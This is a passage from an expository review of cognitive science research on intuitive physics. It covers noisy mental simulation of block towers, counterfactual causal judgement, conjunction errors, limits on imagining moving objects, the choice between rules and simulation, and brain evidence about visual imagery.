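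The later experiments changed the question or the scene. Ten people turned a line to show which way each tower would fall, and for 89% of the towers their average answer was within 45° of the model's. Two experiments used blocks of two colours, one ten times as heavy as the other. In the last, ten people imagined someone bumping a table hard and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off. The tables had different raised obstacles, and in some trials an arrow showed where the bump came from. The correlations with people's average judgements were as follows:

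| Judgement | Full model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no noise) |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no noise) |
| Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 (ignores mass) |
| Which way, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 (ignores mass) |
| Which colour falls off, without an arrow? | 0.89 | 0.68 (ignores obstacles) |
| Which colour falls off, with an arrow? | 0.86 | 0.64 (ignores obstacles) |

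The researchers kept the parameter values from the first experiment unless a new task gave them a reason to change one. They raised $\phi$ for the bumped table, and for the coloured blocks they fitted $\mu$ and got 8, when the true ratio was 10. By contrast, they had to choose the features again for each experiment. This contrast is good evidence that people draw on general knowledge of how objects behave. The evidence that people used the arrow is weaker, because a model that ignored it reached 0.82, which was not reliably worse than 0.86.

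### How many runs go into one judgement

Suppose that a tower falls in 70% of the noisy runs, counting each run simply as "falls" or "stands". Somebody who makes only four runs gets an estimate with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{4}} \approx 0.23$$

This person will see the tower fall in exactly three of the four runs 41% of the time and in all four 24% of the time. In the remaining 35%, it will fall in two or fewer. The same person could therefore be certain on one occasion that the tower will fall and undecided on the next.

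Averaging hides most of this variation. If 13 people each judge the tower six times, and all their runs are independent, the standard error of the average is only about 0.03. A model that makes many runs can therefore match the average closely even if each person makes only a few.

Battaglia and colleagues estimated how many simulation runs people make per judgement from the variation in their answers. The more runs a person pools, the less their answers should vary from trial to trial, and the observed variation matched roughly three to seven runs. This estimate assumes that all the variation comes from the runs. If some of it comes from drifting attention or inconsistent use of the rating scale, the true number would be higher.

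### One model for seven kinds of scene

Most studies of the theory covered one kind of scene, with its own noise settings. A model that needs new settings for towers, billiards and liquids might simply be flexible enough to fit any set of judgments. In *Probabilistic simulation supports generalizable intuitive physics*, Wang, Jedoui and colleagues tested a single model on seven kinds of scene, including falling dominoes, collisions, objects rolling down slopes and objects dropping into containers. They showed 350 people 0.45-second video clips and asked whether a red object would go on to touch a yellow area.

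People were right 81% of the time and tended to make the same mistakes as each other. The model ran each scene 20 times, with six noise parameters covering the objects' positions, rotations and masses and the outcomes of collisions. The researchers fitted these parameters on six kinds of scene and tested the model on the seventh. Its correlation with people's answers was 0.87, the same as when it was fitted on all seven. Without further adjustment, its predictions were also closer than the exact answer to where another 245 people thought the object would land.

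The researchers compared this model with neural networks that had learned from images or video. None of the networks was as accurate as people, and many did little better than chance on kinds of scene missing from their training. The comparison favored the physics engine, which received the three-dimensional layout of each scene while the networks had only pixels. A simpler model avoided that problem by starting from the objects' positions, rotations, sizes, shapes and velocities. It also failed to generalize to new kinds of scene, but it could only add up weighted features. A more flexible network that starts from a description of the objects would be a stronger alternative, and Wang and colleagues list such networks as future work.

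### The comparison with video-game engines

Video games have to produce believable motion in real time on limited hardware. Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017), in *Mind Games*, argue that the brain faces much the same problem and may have arrived at similar shortcuts. They describe several features of game engines that seem to have counterparts in human perception:

- **Static objects.** An engine treats walls and floors as things that never move, which saves it from computing their motion. When experimenters move the walls of a room, adults and children standing inside lose their balance, as if they had assumed that the walls were still and they themselves were falling.
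- **Sleeping objects.** An engine ignores a movable object at rest until something hits it. When one billiard ball strikes another, people say that the first made the second move, not that the second made the first stop. Newton's laws treat the two balls alike, but in an engine the collision "wakes" only the second.
- **Bodies and shapes.** An engine draws an object in detail but computes its collisions with a much simpler outline, called its body. A toy that rights itself when tipped over surprises people. An engine makes the same mistake if it replaces the toy with a simple solid of even density, because the real toy has its weight at the bottom.

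The difference between bodies and shapes might also explain a puzzling finding about infants. A toy duck goes behind one side of a screen and a toy truck comes out of the other. If the screen is then removed to reveal only one toy, one-year-olds are surprised but younger infants are not, even though ten-month-olds can tell ducks from trucks. Ullman and colleagues suggest that the younger infants track only the body, which is similar for both toys. If so, children should notice a change to a very different kind of body. In a study they cite, young children whose memory was under load noticed when a toy duck turned into goo, but not when a toy car turned into a shoe of similar shape.

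Most of these parallels explain results that psychologists already had, and a physics engine has so many shortcuts that some were likely to match those results. Later measurements support coarse bodies more directly. *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026) analysed an earlier experiment in which 178 people watched one polygon move towards another that had become invisible. They pressed a key when they thought the two had met. On average, people responded 31 milliseconds earlier when the moving polygon was heading into a hollow than when it was heading for a bulge, as if they had partly filled in the hollow. In a second task, 50 people were worse at noticing a small triangle added inside a hollow than one added to a bulge. That task required no prediction, so the coarseness may come from how people remember shapes in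 general.

### Judging causes by simulating what would otherwise have happened

Suppose billiard ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. Some theories hold that people decide whether A caused this by looking only at what happened, such as whether A passed force to B. Others hold that people compare what happened with what would have happened without A. A physics engine allows this comparison because it can simulate the scene again without A.

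Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues, in *Eye-tracking causality*, built a model that does this. It removes ball A, lets ball B continue past the point where the two would have collided, and adds a little noise to B's direction at every step. If $e$ is what actually happened, $e'$ is what happens in the rerun, $S$ is the original scene and $C$ is the candidate cause, then the strength of the causal judgement is

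$$P(C \rightarrow e) = P\big(e' \neq e \mid S, \text{remove}(C)\big)$$

If B went through the gate but would have missed it in 90% of the reruns, people should agree strongly that A caused it to go through. If it would have missed in half of them, they should be unsure.

The experiment used 18 clips that varied both how close B came to the edge of the gate and how close it would have come without A. Thirty people watched the clips while a camera tracked their eyes. Ten judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A, ten judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it, and ten judged only how clearly B had gone through or missed. The second group's instructions never mentioned what might have happened, but these people still looked along the path B would have taken without A, while the group that judged only the outcome did not. Smith and colleagues add that people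 looked there more often when they were less certain of the answer, as would be expected if they were running extra mental simulations.

This is stronger evidence than a good fit because it shows part of how people reach an answer. But it does not show that they imagined B moving step by step, since a freely rolling ball follows a straight line and someone could look directly at the end of that line. The causal judgements do not test the engine itself either, because the researchers predicted them from the first group's average answers about what would have happened, not from the engine's output. The results show that people base causal judgements on an imagined alternative, whatever method they use to work it out.

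Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, compared pairs of clips that showed identical events but differed in what would have happened without A. One could make such a pair by placing a wall across the path B would have taken without A, so that B never actually touches it. People's judgements differed greatly within the pairs. A theory based only on actual events cannot explain this, although it could explain some of the earlier judgements if the events differed between those clips.

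The simple comparison fails when there are two sufficient causes. If Billy and Suzy throw stones that hit a bottle at the same moment, people say that both caused it to shatter, even though either stone alone would have been enough. The 2021 model therefore also includes whether a cause affected how the outcome came about. Without Billy's stone, the bottle would have shattered slightly differently. Other versions cover cases where something causes an outcome by not happening, and how far a single block is responsible for keeping a tower up.

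### From hidden masses to hidden goals

People can also use an engine to infer things they cannot see. Imagine a precarious tower of purple and green blocks that stays standing. Suppose that it would stand in 80% of runs if the purple blocks were the heavier ones, and in 20% if the green blocks were. Someone who started with no preference should now be 80% confident that the purple blocks are heavier. This is an application of Bayes' rule,

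$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{effect}) \propto P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})\,P(\text{cause})$$

in which the engine supplies the first term on the right. Smith and colleagues describe experiments in which people inferred masses from towers in this way.

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, extended the method from masses to goals. They made 500 short animations in which two simple shapes move among walls and objects, sometimes helping and sometimes hindering each other. Their model proposes a goal and a strength for each shape, and a relationship between them. A planner then chooses actions that fit the proposal, and a physics engine works out how the shapes and objects would move. The closer the simulated paths are to the real ones, the higher the probability the model assigns to the proposal. It then revises the proposal, concentrating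 on the part of the animation where the paths differed most.

The researchers tested the model on 100 animations that 200 people had also judged. Its correlation with people's judgements was 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. The correlations for all the rival models were below 0.6, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from 2025. The most informative rival was a version of the model that reasoned about goals but had no physics engine. It was good at recognising when two shapes had no relationship, but identified only 35% of goals correctly in those same scenes. The physics thus seems to matter most when the answer depends on details such as whether a shape is strong enough to push an object.

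The model was weakest when each shape's goal was to take the same object to a different place. It identified 59% of the goals in these scenes, while people identified 76%. It also needs a large number of simulations for each animation, and Ying and colleagues accept that people probably don't form quick impressions of others this way. The work shows that knowledge of physics affects how people interpret behaviour, but does less to explain how they apply that knowledge so fast. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, argues more broadly that people judge responsibility in social situations by the same kind of simulation they use for billiard balls.

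### What a good fit leaves open

A high correlation shows that people answer as if they had run noisy simulations. Other methods can also produce graded, uncertain answers. *Life and Understanding*, which asks what the model's success would reveal about the brain, uses the example of two weights balancing on a plank. The plank balances when

$$w_1 L_1 = w_2 L_2$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are their distances from the pivot. A person who applies this rule with slightly wrong estimates of the distances will be confident in clear cases and unsure in close ones, without imagining the plank tipping. *When it all falls down*, a study of how physical reasoning relates to spatial ability, similarly expects people's predictions to be probabilistic whether they come from simulation, rules or a mixture.

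The success of one set of parameters across many scenes is harder to explain in this way, because a rule about planks doesn't apply to dominoes. This success suggests that people have general knowledge of objects and forces that they can apply to new situations. But using this knowledge need not involve a step-by-step simulation. According to *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, the central question is whether the brain repeatedly updates the objects' state over short intervals. People's answers alone can't settle this, because a different process could produce the same answers. Anderson made much the same point about images. People's errors and brain recordings provide better tests.

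The theory also allows for mental pictures but doesn't require them. In *Chain-of-Time*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) divide a mental physics engine into three parts. The first converts what a person sees into a description of the objects, the second simulates how those objects change over time, and the third, which is optional, turns the result back into an image.

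## Where human physical reasoning departs from simulation

If people judge a block tower by running noisy simulations, they may misjudge where a block is, but they should not lose track of a whole block. Across those runs, two events can't happen together more often than either one happens, so people should never judge the pair to be more likely than one of the events. Critics of the physics-engine theory have found several mistakes that it rules out. Much of the debate since has been about whether these mistakes mean that people don't simulate, or that they simulate with less computation than the original model used.

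### Judging two events likelier than one of them

In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) showed 60 people short animations of a sphere dropping towards a hole in a field of grass while a cannonball flew towards the sphere. Each clip stopped after about 0.7 seconds, well before the two could meet. On one viewing, people estimated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. On another, they estimated the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. Being hit first is only one way for the sphere to end up on the grass, so the second outcome can't be more probable than the first. Yet people gave the second an average of 44.7% and the first 37.4%.

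Psychologists know this error as the conjunction fallacy. In the classic example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge it likelier that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. The error is a problem for the physics-engine theory because somebody who counts outcomes over a set of runs cannot make it. Suppose that a person makes ten runs of one scene:

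| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannonball hits sphere | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – | yes | – | 6 |
| Sphere ends on grass | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | 5 |
| Both | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | 4 |

This person should answer 50% for the grass and 40% for both events. Every run that counts towards "both" also counts towards "grass", so the total for "both" can never be higher than the total for "grass". This holds even if the physics in the runs is badly wrong.

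People may run new simulations for each question, in which case chance can make the conjunction seem more likely than the grass alone. If the true proportions are 40% for the conjunction and 50% for the grass alone, a person who makes only four runs per question will get a higher proportion for the conjunction about a quarter of the time, and for the grass alone nearly half the time. Over many people and scenes, the average ratings will settle at 40% and 50%, so small samples can't explain a higher average rating for the conjunction.

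The wording of the question does not explain the error either. People sometimes read "and" loosely, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", so the researchers gave another 180 people one of three versions, including "How likely is it that both will happen". The average gap was again about 7 percentage points, with no detectable difference between versions. A third experiment tested 100 people on new kinds of scene. The gap was 10 points for two balls flying towards a bucket, 4 points for a ball that might bounce off a backstop into a tube, and 5 points for still pictures of block towers in which one block might be heavy or light. However, *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the error in some new scenes but not in others.

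The physical version also seems to have its own cause. In the follow-up studies that Ludwin-Peery reported in *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors*, people who made large errors about Linda often made large errors about dice too, but the size of their physical errors was unrelated to either. The cause may therefore lie in how people reason about physical events. For example, people may simulate events properly but combine the results of those simulations in a biased way, a possibility that Ludwin-Peery and colleagues mention but do not test.

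### Leaving objects out of the simulation

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, propose that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question. To judge whether a cannonball will hit a falling sphere, people have to simulate the cannonball. But if the question mentions only the sphere and the grass, they can ignore the cannonball, and the sphere then drops straight down in their simulation.

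Let $H$ stand for a hit, $G$ for the sphere ending up on the grass, and $s$ for the probability that a person includes the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. The model's judgement of the single event is

$$P(G) = s\,\big[P(H)\,P(G \mid H) + (1-P(H))\,P(G \mid \neg H)\big] + (1-s)\,P(G \mid \neg H)$$

The part in square brackets is the full simulation, which allows for both a hit and a miss. The last term covers the people who leave the cannonball out, or the occasions when people do. The conjunction always requires the cannonball, so its probability is $P(H)\,P(G \mid H)$.

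In a hypothetical example, a sphere is directly above the hole and a well-aimed cannonball has an 80% chance of hitting it. The sphere ends up on the grass 70% of the time if it is hit and 5% of the time if it isn't. The probability that the sphere is hit and ends up on the grass is therefore 56%. A full simulation gives 57% for the grass alone, so there is no conjunction fallacy. But if people leave out the cannonball 13% of the time, their average estimate for the grass alone falls to 50%, and the conjunction seems more likely by 6 points.

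The model also predicts when the error should disappear. If the sphere starts above the grass, it will probably land there with or without the cannonball, so forgetting the cannonball causes little error. Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 people and 15 scenes, which combined five starting positions with three cannonball paths. Over all the scenes, people correctly rated the conjunction lower than the single event, by 6 points, but in the scenes that resembled the original ones, they rated it 9 points higher. The model fitted best with $s = 0.87$, and its predicted gaps correlated with the real ones at 0.91.

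This is a good answer to the cannonball experiment, because the researchers predicted the pattern in advance and it covers scenes where people reason correctly. It is weaker evidence that people simulate, because the model contains no physics engine. The researchers took $P(H)$ and the other terms on the right side of the equation from the same people's ratings. Someone who estimated the chance of a hit by a rule of thumb, and sometimes forgot the cannonball, would satisfy the same equation. People also made the error in some starting positions where the model predicted little or none.

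It is less clear how the idea would explain the error with the block towers. A person can ignore a cannonball and still have a scene to simulate, but leaving out a block changes the tower being judged. The single question there was whether the tower would stay standing, and the conjunction added that the red block was heavy. The idea could explain the error only if people kept the red block but sometimes assumed it was light unless the question suggested otherwise. That shortcut is plausible, but it differs from ignoring an object, and Bass and colleagues did not test it. They do suggest another variation for the many people who expect an object dropped from an aeroplane to fall straight down, who may simulate the fall but ignore the object's forward speed. Each extension makes the theory harder to refute unless researchers can say beforehand what people will leave out, and Bass and colleagues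 do not settle how people decide what is relevant.

### One moving object at a time

People may also simplify because they cannot do otherwise. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman report nine experiments, with 313 people, on how many moving objects people can imagine at once. Some participants watched an animated ball bounce and then vanish, imagined the rest of its motion, and indicated when it would have hit the ground. Their estimates were close to the correct time. Others did the same with two balls that bounced in different rhythms.

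The researchers compared two models of how people mentally follow two balls after they vanish. In the parallel model, people imagine both balls moving at once, and in the serial model, they imagine one at a time. If one ball would land 1 second after vanishing and the other after 1.5 seconds, the parallel model predicts responses at 1 and 1.5 seconds, while the serial model predicts 1 and 2.5 seconds because people start on the second ball only after finishing the first. People's responses fitted the serial model better.

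Further experiments showed that the bottleneck did not come from the difficulty of giving two responses. It remained when the balls passed behind something instead of vanishing, and when the physics was extremely simple. Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025) reports that bonus pay for accuracy made no difference, so people were probably not just saving effort. People did much better when both balls stayed visible until they landed. Very strong grouping cues, such as two balls moving in tandem, reduced the bottleneck but did not remove it.

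Ullman had expected a limit of three or four, in line with earlier research on attention. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* reports experiments in which people tracked four visible moving objects, or eight when the objects moved slowly enough. The limit for static images is also higher than one. In a study Keogh describes in Undark, imagined patterns influenced what people saw next, but this influence fell to chance when people had to imagine three or four at once. The images also became less vivid and less precise as their number grew. According to *The Same or Different?*, a conference abstract on imagery and visual memory, people can imagine about as many simple objects as they can hold in visual memory. These results suggest that people can hold a few imagined objects in place but have trouble updating more than one of them.

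A serial bottleneck would help explain the results of an earlier experiment. In *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (2019), Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues showed 60 people the first two seconds of scenes with two separate events, such as two balls rolling down different series of ramps, and asked which ball would reach the ground first. People got 4.8 out of 12 right on average, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had chosen misleading scenes, in which the eventual loser was moving faster or had fewer obstacles left, so the score is a poor measure of everyday accuracy. But a simulation engine that advances both balls by the same small time step should not be misled by a head start. Someone who can simulate only one ball at a time has to time two separate runs and compare them, and may find it easier to pick the ball that looks further ahead.

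The bottleneck is harder to reconcile with the block-tower experiments. When a tower of ten blocks falls, all ten can be moving and affecting one another at once, and the model of Battaglia and colleagues updates them together. People might treat the tower as one or two groups, and Balaban and Ullman found the bottleneck smaller when objects could be grouped. They might also simulate only until the first block slips, which is enough to tell whether the tower will fall but not how far each block will roll. Or the limit might apply to deliberate imagining but not to faster predictions made while looking at a scene. In the tower experiments, people could still see a picture of the tower, whereas they had to keep the vanished balls in mind.

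### Coarse shapes and missing blocks

People also seem to simplify the shapes of objects. In the polygon experiment that Gizdov and colleagues analysed, they responded as if hollows were partly filled in. The experiment used eight shapes and six collision times to make 48 pairs of videos, and the videos in each pair differed only in the side facing the collision. People responded consistently earlier to hollows, which suggests that they were filling them in. If they had only been unsure of the outline, they would have placed the edge sometimes too far out and sometimes too far in, on both hollows and bulges. Previous analyses placed the shape that people use somewhere between the true outline and the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would take if stretched round the object.

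Gizdov and colleagues then asked where such shapes might come from. They trained 16 versions of image-segmentation networks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object, and used the marked areas to predict the same collisions. Networks with little training marked areas too coarse to match people's responses, while fully trained ones traced the outline so accurately that the difference between hollows and bulges became too small. The best match came partway through training, and larger networks tended to reach it sooner. Simple geometric operations on the true outlines matched people's responses equally well, but the network results show that a general-purpose learner can arrive at coarse shapes without anyone designing them in. The researchers suggest that limited resources may keep the brain at a similar stage.

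Simulation that uses coarse shapes is less accurate, but it is still simulation. Another result from the 2019 experiments by Ludwin-Peery and colleagues is harder to reconcile with simulation. They showed 100 people an unstable tower of ten coloured blocks next to four pictures of collapsed blocks, and asked which showed the tower after it fell. The wrong pictures contained an impossible change, such as a missing block or a block of the wrong dimensions. People chose correctly in 6.3 of 14 cases on average, where guessing would give 3.5. They spotted a single missing block 59% of the time. When one block had changed its dimensions, they were right only 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

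Ludwin-Peery and colleagues argue that a simulation has to keep track of every block, because losing one would change how the others fall, so people should notice when the final pile contains the wrong set of blocks. This assumes that people can inspect the end of a simulation in enough detail to compare it with a picture, which they may not be able to do. In *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition* (2025), Balaban and Ullman propose that the mind separates the physics of a scene from its appearance, as a video game does, so a simulation of the physics might leave out colour. It is less likely to leave out shape, since a plank and a cube fall differently. Half of the participants also said that they had used specific rules or heuristics, and only 19 gave answers that suggested simulation alone, so many of them may never have tried to simulate the collapse. *Limits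 on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2021) sets out the full case that any simulation theory must claim that people keep track of objects, keep events in order and obey the laws of probability.

### Pulleys and gears

Experiments on machinery suggest that people work through a scene in pieces. In 1992, Mary Hegarty showed people diagrams of systems with three pulleys, one or two ropes and a weight, and recorded where they looked while they worked out how the parts would move. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) reports her conclusion that people simulate how one component affects the next and follow the chain of causes through the system, rather than picturing the whole system moving at once. For example, if the rope moves to the right over the top pulley, a person infers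 that the pulley turns clockwise, then that the rope on its far side comes down, and so on to the weight.

This piecemeal method requires keeping only one interaction in mind at a time, so it would suit a person who can move only one imagined object. It gives the right answer as long as each part depends only on the parts before it. It can fail when the chain of parts forms a loop, as the example of gears shows.

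Daniel Schwartz and John Black's knob-and-groove problem showed that people can either picture two gears turning or compare lengths of rim. Schwartz and Black also studied longer chains of gears, asking, for example, which way the last of five gears in a row turns if the first turns clockwise. People begin by simulating the gears one after another, but after some problems they find a rule and no longer need the simulation.

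The rule follows from what happens where two gears touch. The teeth of both must move in the same direction at that point, so the gears themselves turn in opposite directions. Write $d_k = +1$ if gear $k$ turns clockwise and $-1$ if it turns anticlockwise. Then $d_{k+1} = -d_k$, and for a row of $n$ gears

$$d_n = (-1)^{\,n-1}\, d_1$$

The last gear in a row turns the same way as the first if the number of gears is odd, and the opposite way if it is even. If the first gear turns clockwise, a person can use this rule to work out that the fifth and the 101st do too, without picturing every gear.

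Now bend the row into a closed ring, so that the last gear also touches the first. These two must turn in opposite directions as well, which adds the condition $d_1 = -d_n$. Substituting the formula for $d_n$ gives

$$d_1 = (-1)^{\,n}\, d_1$$

If $n$ is even, this is always true and the ring turns. If $n$ is odd, it becomes $d_1 = -d_1$, which is true only if the gear stands still, so the whole ring locks. In a triangle of three gears, for example, if the first turns clockwise, the second must turn anticlockwise and the third clockwise, but the third also touches the first, and two touching gears can't both turn clockwise. Somebody who simulates the chain piece by piece will get a direction for every gear and may stop there, unaware that the ring is jammed, unless they go back and check the last gear against the first. Somebody who uses the rule can see immediately that the ring is jammed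 and why.

Imagining a motion sometimes works better than applying a rule. Davis and colleagues describe a problem that Schwartz used in 1999, in which two glasses of equal height, one narrow and one wide, are filled to the same level, and people must say which has to tilt further before water pours out. The answer is the narrow glass, because the water must rise by the same height over a shorter distance from the middle to the rim. Of 20 people who answered without visualising the glasses, 19 were wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better.

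The way a problem is presented also affects which method people choose, and may affect their answers. In the two-gear experiments, realistic drawings encouraged people to picture the rotation, while schematic ones like those in a geometry book encouraged them to compare lengths. When people drew the path a pendulum's weight would take after someone cut the string, they often got even the general shape wrong, but they were much more accurate when they placed a bucket to catch it. Davis and colleagues take this kind of difference as evidence against a single mechanism that contains the correct physics. It is equally good evidence that people have some accurate physical knowledge that they don't use when they give explicit answers.

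### Choosing between rules and simulation

If people have both methods, something has to determine which one they use. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, propose that people choose whichever is worth the effort. For a strategy $S$ and a problem $P$, they define the value of computation as

$$\text{VoC}(S,P) = E\big[U(S,P) - C(S,P)\big]$$

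where $U$ is the benefit of the answer, $C$ is the cost of getting it in time and mental effort, and $E$ is the average over the different ways the strategy might turn out. People should settle on the strategy with the highest total value over the problems they expect to meet.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the effort of answering subtracts 0.05 points for a rule and 0.25 for simulation. On an easy set of problems, the rule is right 80% of the time and simulation 90%. After subtracting effort, the rule averages 0.75 points and simulation 0.65, so people should use the rule and accept the extra mistakes. On a harder set, the rule is right only 50% of the time and simulation 80%. The rule then averages 0.45 and simulation 0.55, so people should simulate.

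Smith and his co-authors studied this choice with balance beams, because earlier researchers had mostly used rules to explain judgements about beams and simulation to explain judgements about block towers. The simplest rule, common in young children, is that the side with more weight goes down. This rule fails when three blocks sit two units from the pivot on one side and two identical blocks sit four units from it on the other. The turning effects are $3 \times 2 = 6$ and $2 \times 4 = 8$, so the side with less weight goes down. In the study's model, people can combine methods into a short program. They might first check whether the two sides are the same and, if so, answer that the beam will balance. If not, they might check whether one side is heavier, and simulate only if neither check gives an answer.

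This account predicts that a person will behave like a rule-follower on some beams and like a simulator on others. In five experiments with more realistic beams, including irregular shapes and materials of different density, a mixture of rules and simulation could explain people's answers, but neither could alone. When the researchers changed which kinds of beam people were likely to see, people changed the mixture in the direction that made them more efficient. The model also explains an old puzzle about why children do better on beams where one side has a far greater turning effect, even when a fixed rule would treat all the beams alike. A noisy simulation gives clearer answers in such cases. Some neural networks that contain neither rules nor a simulator do too, so the puzzle alone is not a reason to prefer the mixture.

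The theory also predicts that people will stop using simulation as it takes more computation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation-Heuristics Dual-Process Model for Intuitive Physics*, asked people to predict how far a container must tilt before marbles pour out. A simulation model matched their answers when the simulated event was short, but a simple linear rule matched better when the event lasted longer than a certain time. People should also skip simulation when a rule is certain to work. In a 2013 experiment that Davis and colleagues describe, people predicted whether a bouncing ball would reach a red or a green target first. Their guesses over time generally fitted a noisy simulation, except when obstacles left the ball no way to reach one target without passing the other. In those cases, people reached the answer much earlier than the simulation model did. Sosa, Gershman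 and Ullman (2022), in *Combining mental simulation and abstract reasoning explains people's reaction time*, also explain people's response times in bouncing-ball tasks by a combination of simulation and reasoning.

Hybrid accounts fit more of the evidence than either pure theory, but they are also more flexible. To find the best strategy exactly, people would have to try every strategy on every problem, which would defeat the purpose of choosing between them, so Smith and his co-authors suppose that people learn from experience roughly how useful each one is. A researcher who doesn't know how much effort simulation takes a given person can explain any choice afterwards by assuming that the effort was high or low. The marble experiment partly avoids this because the duration of the simulated event indicates the effort independently of people's answers. The number of vanished balls could be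 used in the same way. If people can move only one imagined object at a time, each additional independent object should make simulation slower and lead them to use rules sooner.

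## Brain recordings, stimulation and brain damage

Anderson thought that evidence about the brain might settle what format mental images have. If people use the same cells to imagine an apple as to see one, imagery presumably shares a format with vision. A brain scan can show where activity changes when people imagine, but the change could be a by-product. Disrupting an area, or studying people who have lost it to injury, can show whether imagery depends on it. To learn about format, researchers also have to know how the cells in that area represent what a person sees.

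### The map in early visual cortex

Early visual cortex lies at the back of the head and includes the primary visual cortex (V1), where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Neighbouring cells in V1 respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, so when somebody looks at a triangle, the active cells form a stretched triangle on the surface of the brain. *Spiking the Mind* (Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson, 2026) reports that a V1 cell covers only about 1° of the visual field on average and responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Cells near the top of the visual hierarchy, in the temporal lobe, cover about 30° and respond most strongly to complex things such as faces.

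V1 is therefore an obvious place to look for Kosslyn's visual buffer. Parts of its map correspond to parts of the triangle, much as the definition of a depictive representation requires. V1 can also receive signals that don't come from the eyes, because the visual system has connections running back from higher areas, about twice as many as run forward.

In 1999, Kosslyn and his colleagues scanned people who were picturing sets of stripes and found activity in V1 and the areas next to it, as *Neural Pathways Conveying Novisual Information to the Visual Cortex* reports. The researchers also applied repeated magnetic pulses over V1, which temporarily disrupt the cortex underneath, and people then did worse both when they imagined the stripes and when they saw them. The pulses are better evidence than the scan that imagery needs V1, because disrupting a by-product of imagery should not make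 people worse at the task. But a pulse over V1 also excites cells that send signals through the rest of the visual system and as far as the frontal lobes. *Visual mental imagery engages the left fusiform gyrus* (Spagna, Hajhajate and colleagues, 2021) therefore suggests that the disruption may have happened in areas that receive these signals. It also cites a 2020 experiment in which Rebecca Keogh and colleagues used a weak electric current to make visual cortex less excitable. People's mental images became stronger, which is hard to explain if a stronger image simply means more activity in visual cortex.

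Other scanning studies gave mixed results. *Mental Imagery: Functional Mechanisms and Clinical Applications* (Pearson and colleagues, 2015) counts at least 20 studies between 1993 and 2010 that looked for activity in early visual cortex during imagery. Many found none above baseline, and slightly more found some. Kosslyn and William Thompson had earlier compared such conflicting studies in *When is early visual cortex activated during visual mental imagery?* (2003) and found that three features of the studies accounted for all the systematic differences in their results.

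### Reading imagined content from scans

Most of these studies measured an area's average activity, which can miss a great deal. For example, imagining an X might raise activity in half of an area and lower it in the other half, while imagining an O does the reverse. The average is the same for both letters, but a program that has learned the two patterns can identify which letter a person is imagining, a method researchers call decoding.

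Mark Stokes and colleagues trained such a program on scans of people looking at the letters X and O. It could then use activity in the lateral occipital complex, an area beyond early visual cortex that responds to shapes, to tell which letter people were imagining. Leila Reddy and colleagues did something similar with tools, food, faces and buildings. These results are good evidence that imagined and seen things produce similar patterns of activity. *Multivariate cross-classification*, a review of the method, presents them as a more direct test of this than earlier scans could provide.

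Similar patterns need not be pictures. In a follow-up by Stokes and colleagues, the program could identify an imagined letter even when it had learned from letters that appeared elsewhere in the visual field. So part of the pattern in that area represents shape independently of position, whereas a depictive representation has to give the shape a position. Other researchers, however, have found patterns in high-level visual areas that depend on where people imagine an object.

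Decoding from early visual cortex bears more directly on the depictive theory. Thomas Naselaris and colleagues modelled how small patches of early visual cortex respond to edges at different angles, and used the model to work out which of many paintings a person was imagining. But success has depended on the task. Ragni, Tucciarelli and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding stimulus identity in occipital, parietal and inferotemporal cortices*, note that earlier researchers could decode the angle of imagined stripes from V1, but not more complex things such as common objects. V1 may contribute mainly when an image needs fine visual detail. Even when decoding succeeds, it shows only that early visual cortex contains the information, not that the rest of the brain uses it.

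Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also can't show exactly what the cells are doing. It measures changes in blood flow and oxygen, which follow the signals arriving in an area more closely than the electrical spikes its cells send out. Blood oxygen can rise even while spiking falls. Koenig-Robert and colleagues therefore propose that imagery works by quieting cells in early visual cortex, whereas seeing makes them fire more. When a person imagines a vertical bar, signals from higher areas might suppress cells that prefer other angles, so that the cells for vertical edges stand out. This would change the pattern of activity without raising the average, and it would help explain why mental images are usually fainter than things people see. It would also fit Keogh's result. The proposal is hard to test in people, because no one has recorded spikes from human early visual cortex during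 imagery. It is compatible with a picture-like format, because suppressing some cells can still leave a picture-like pattern of activity in the rest.

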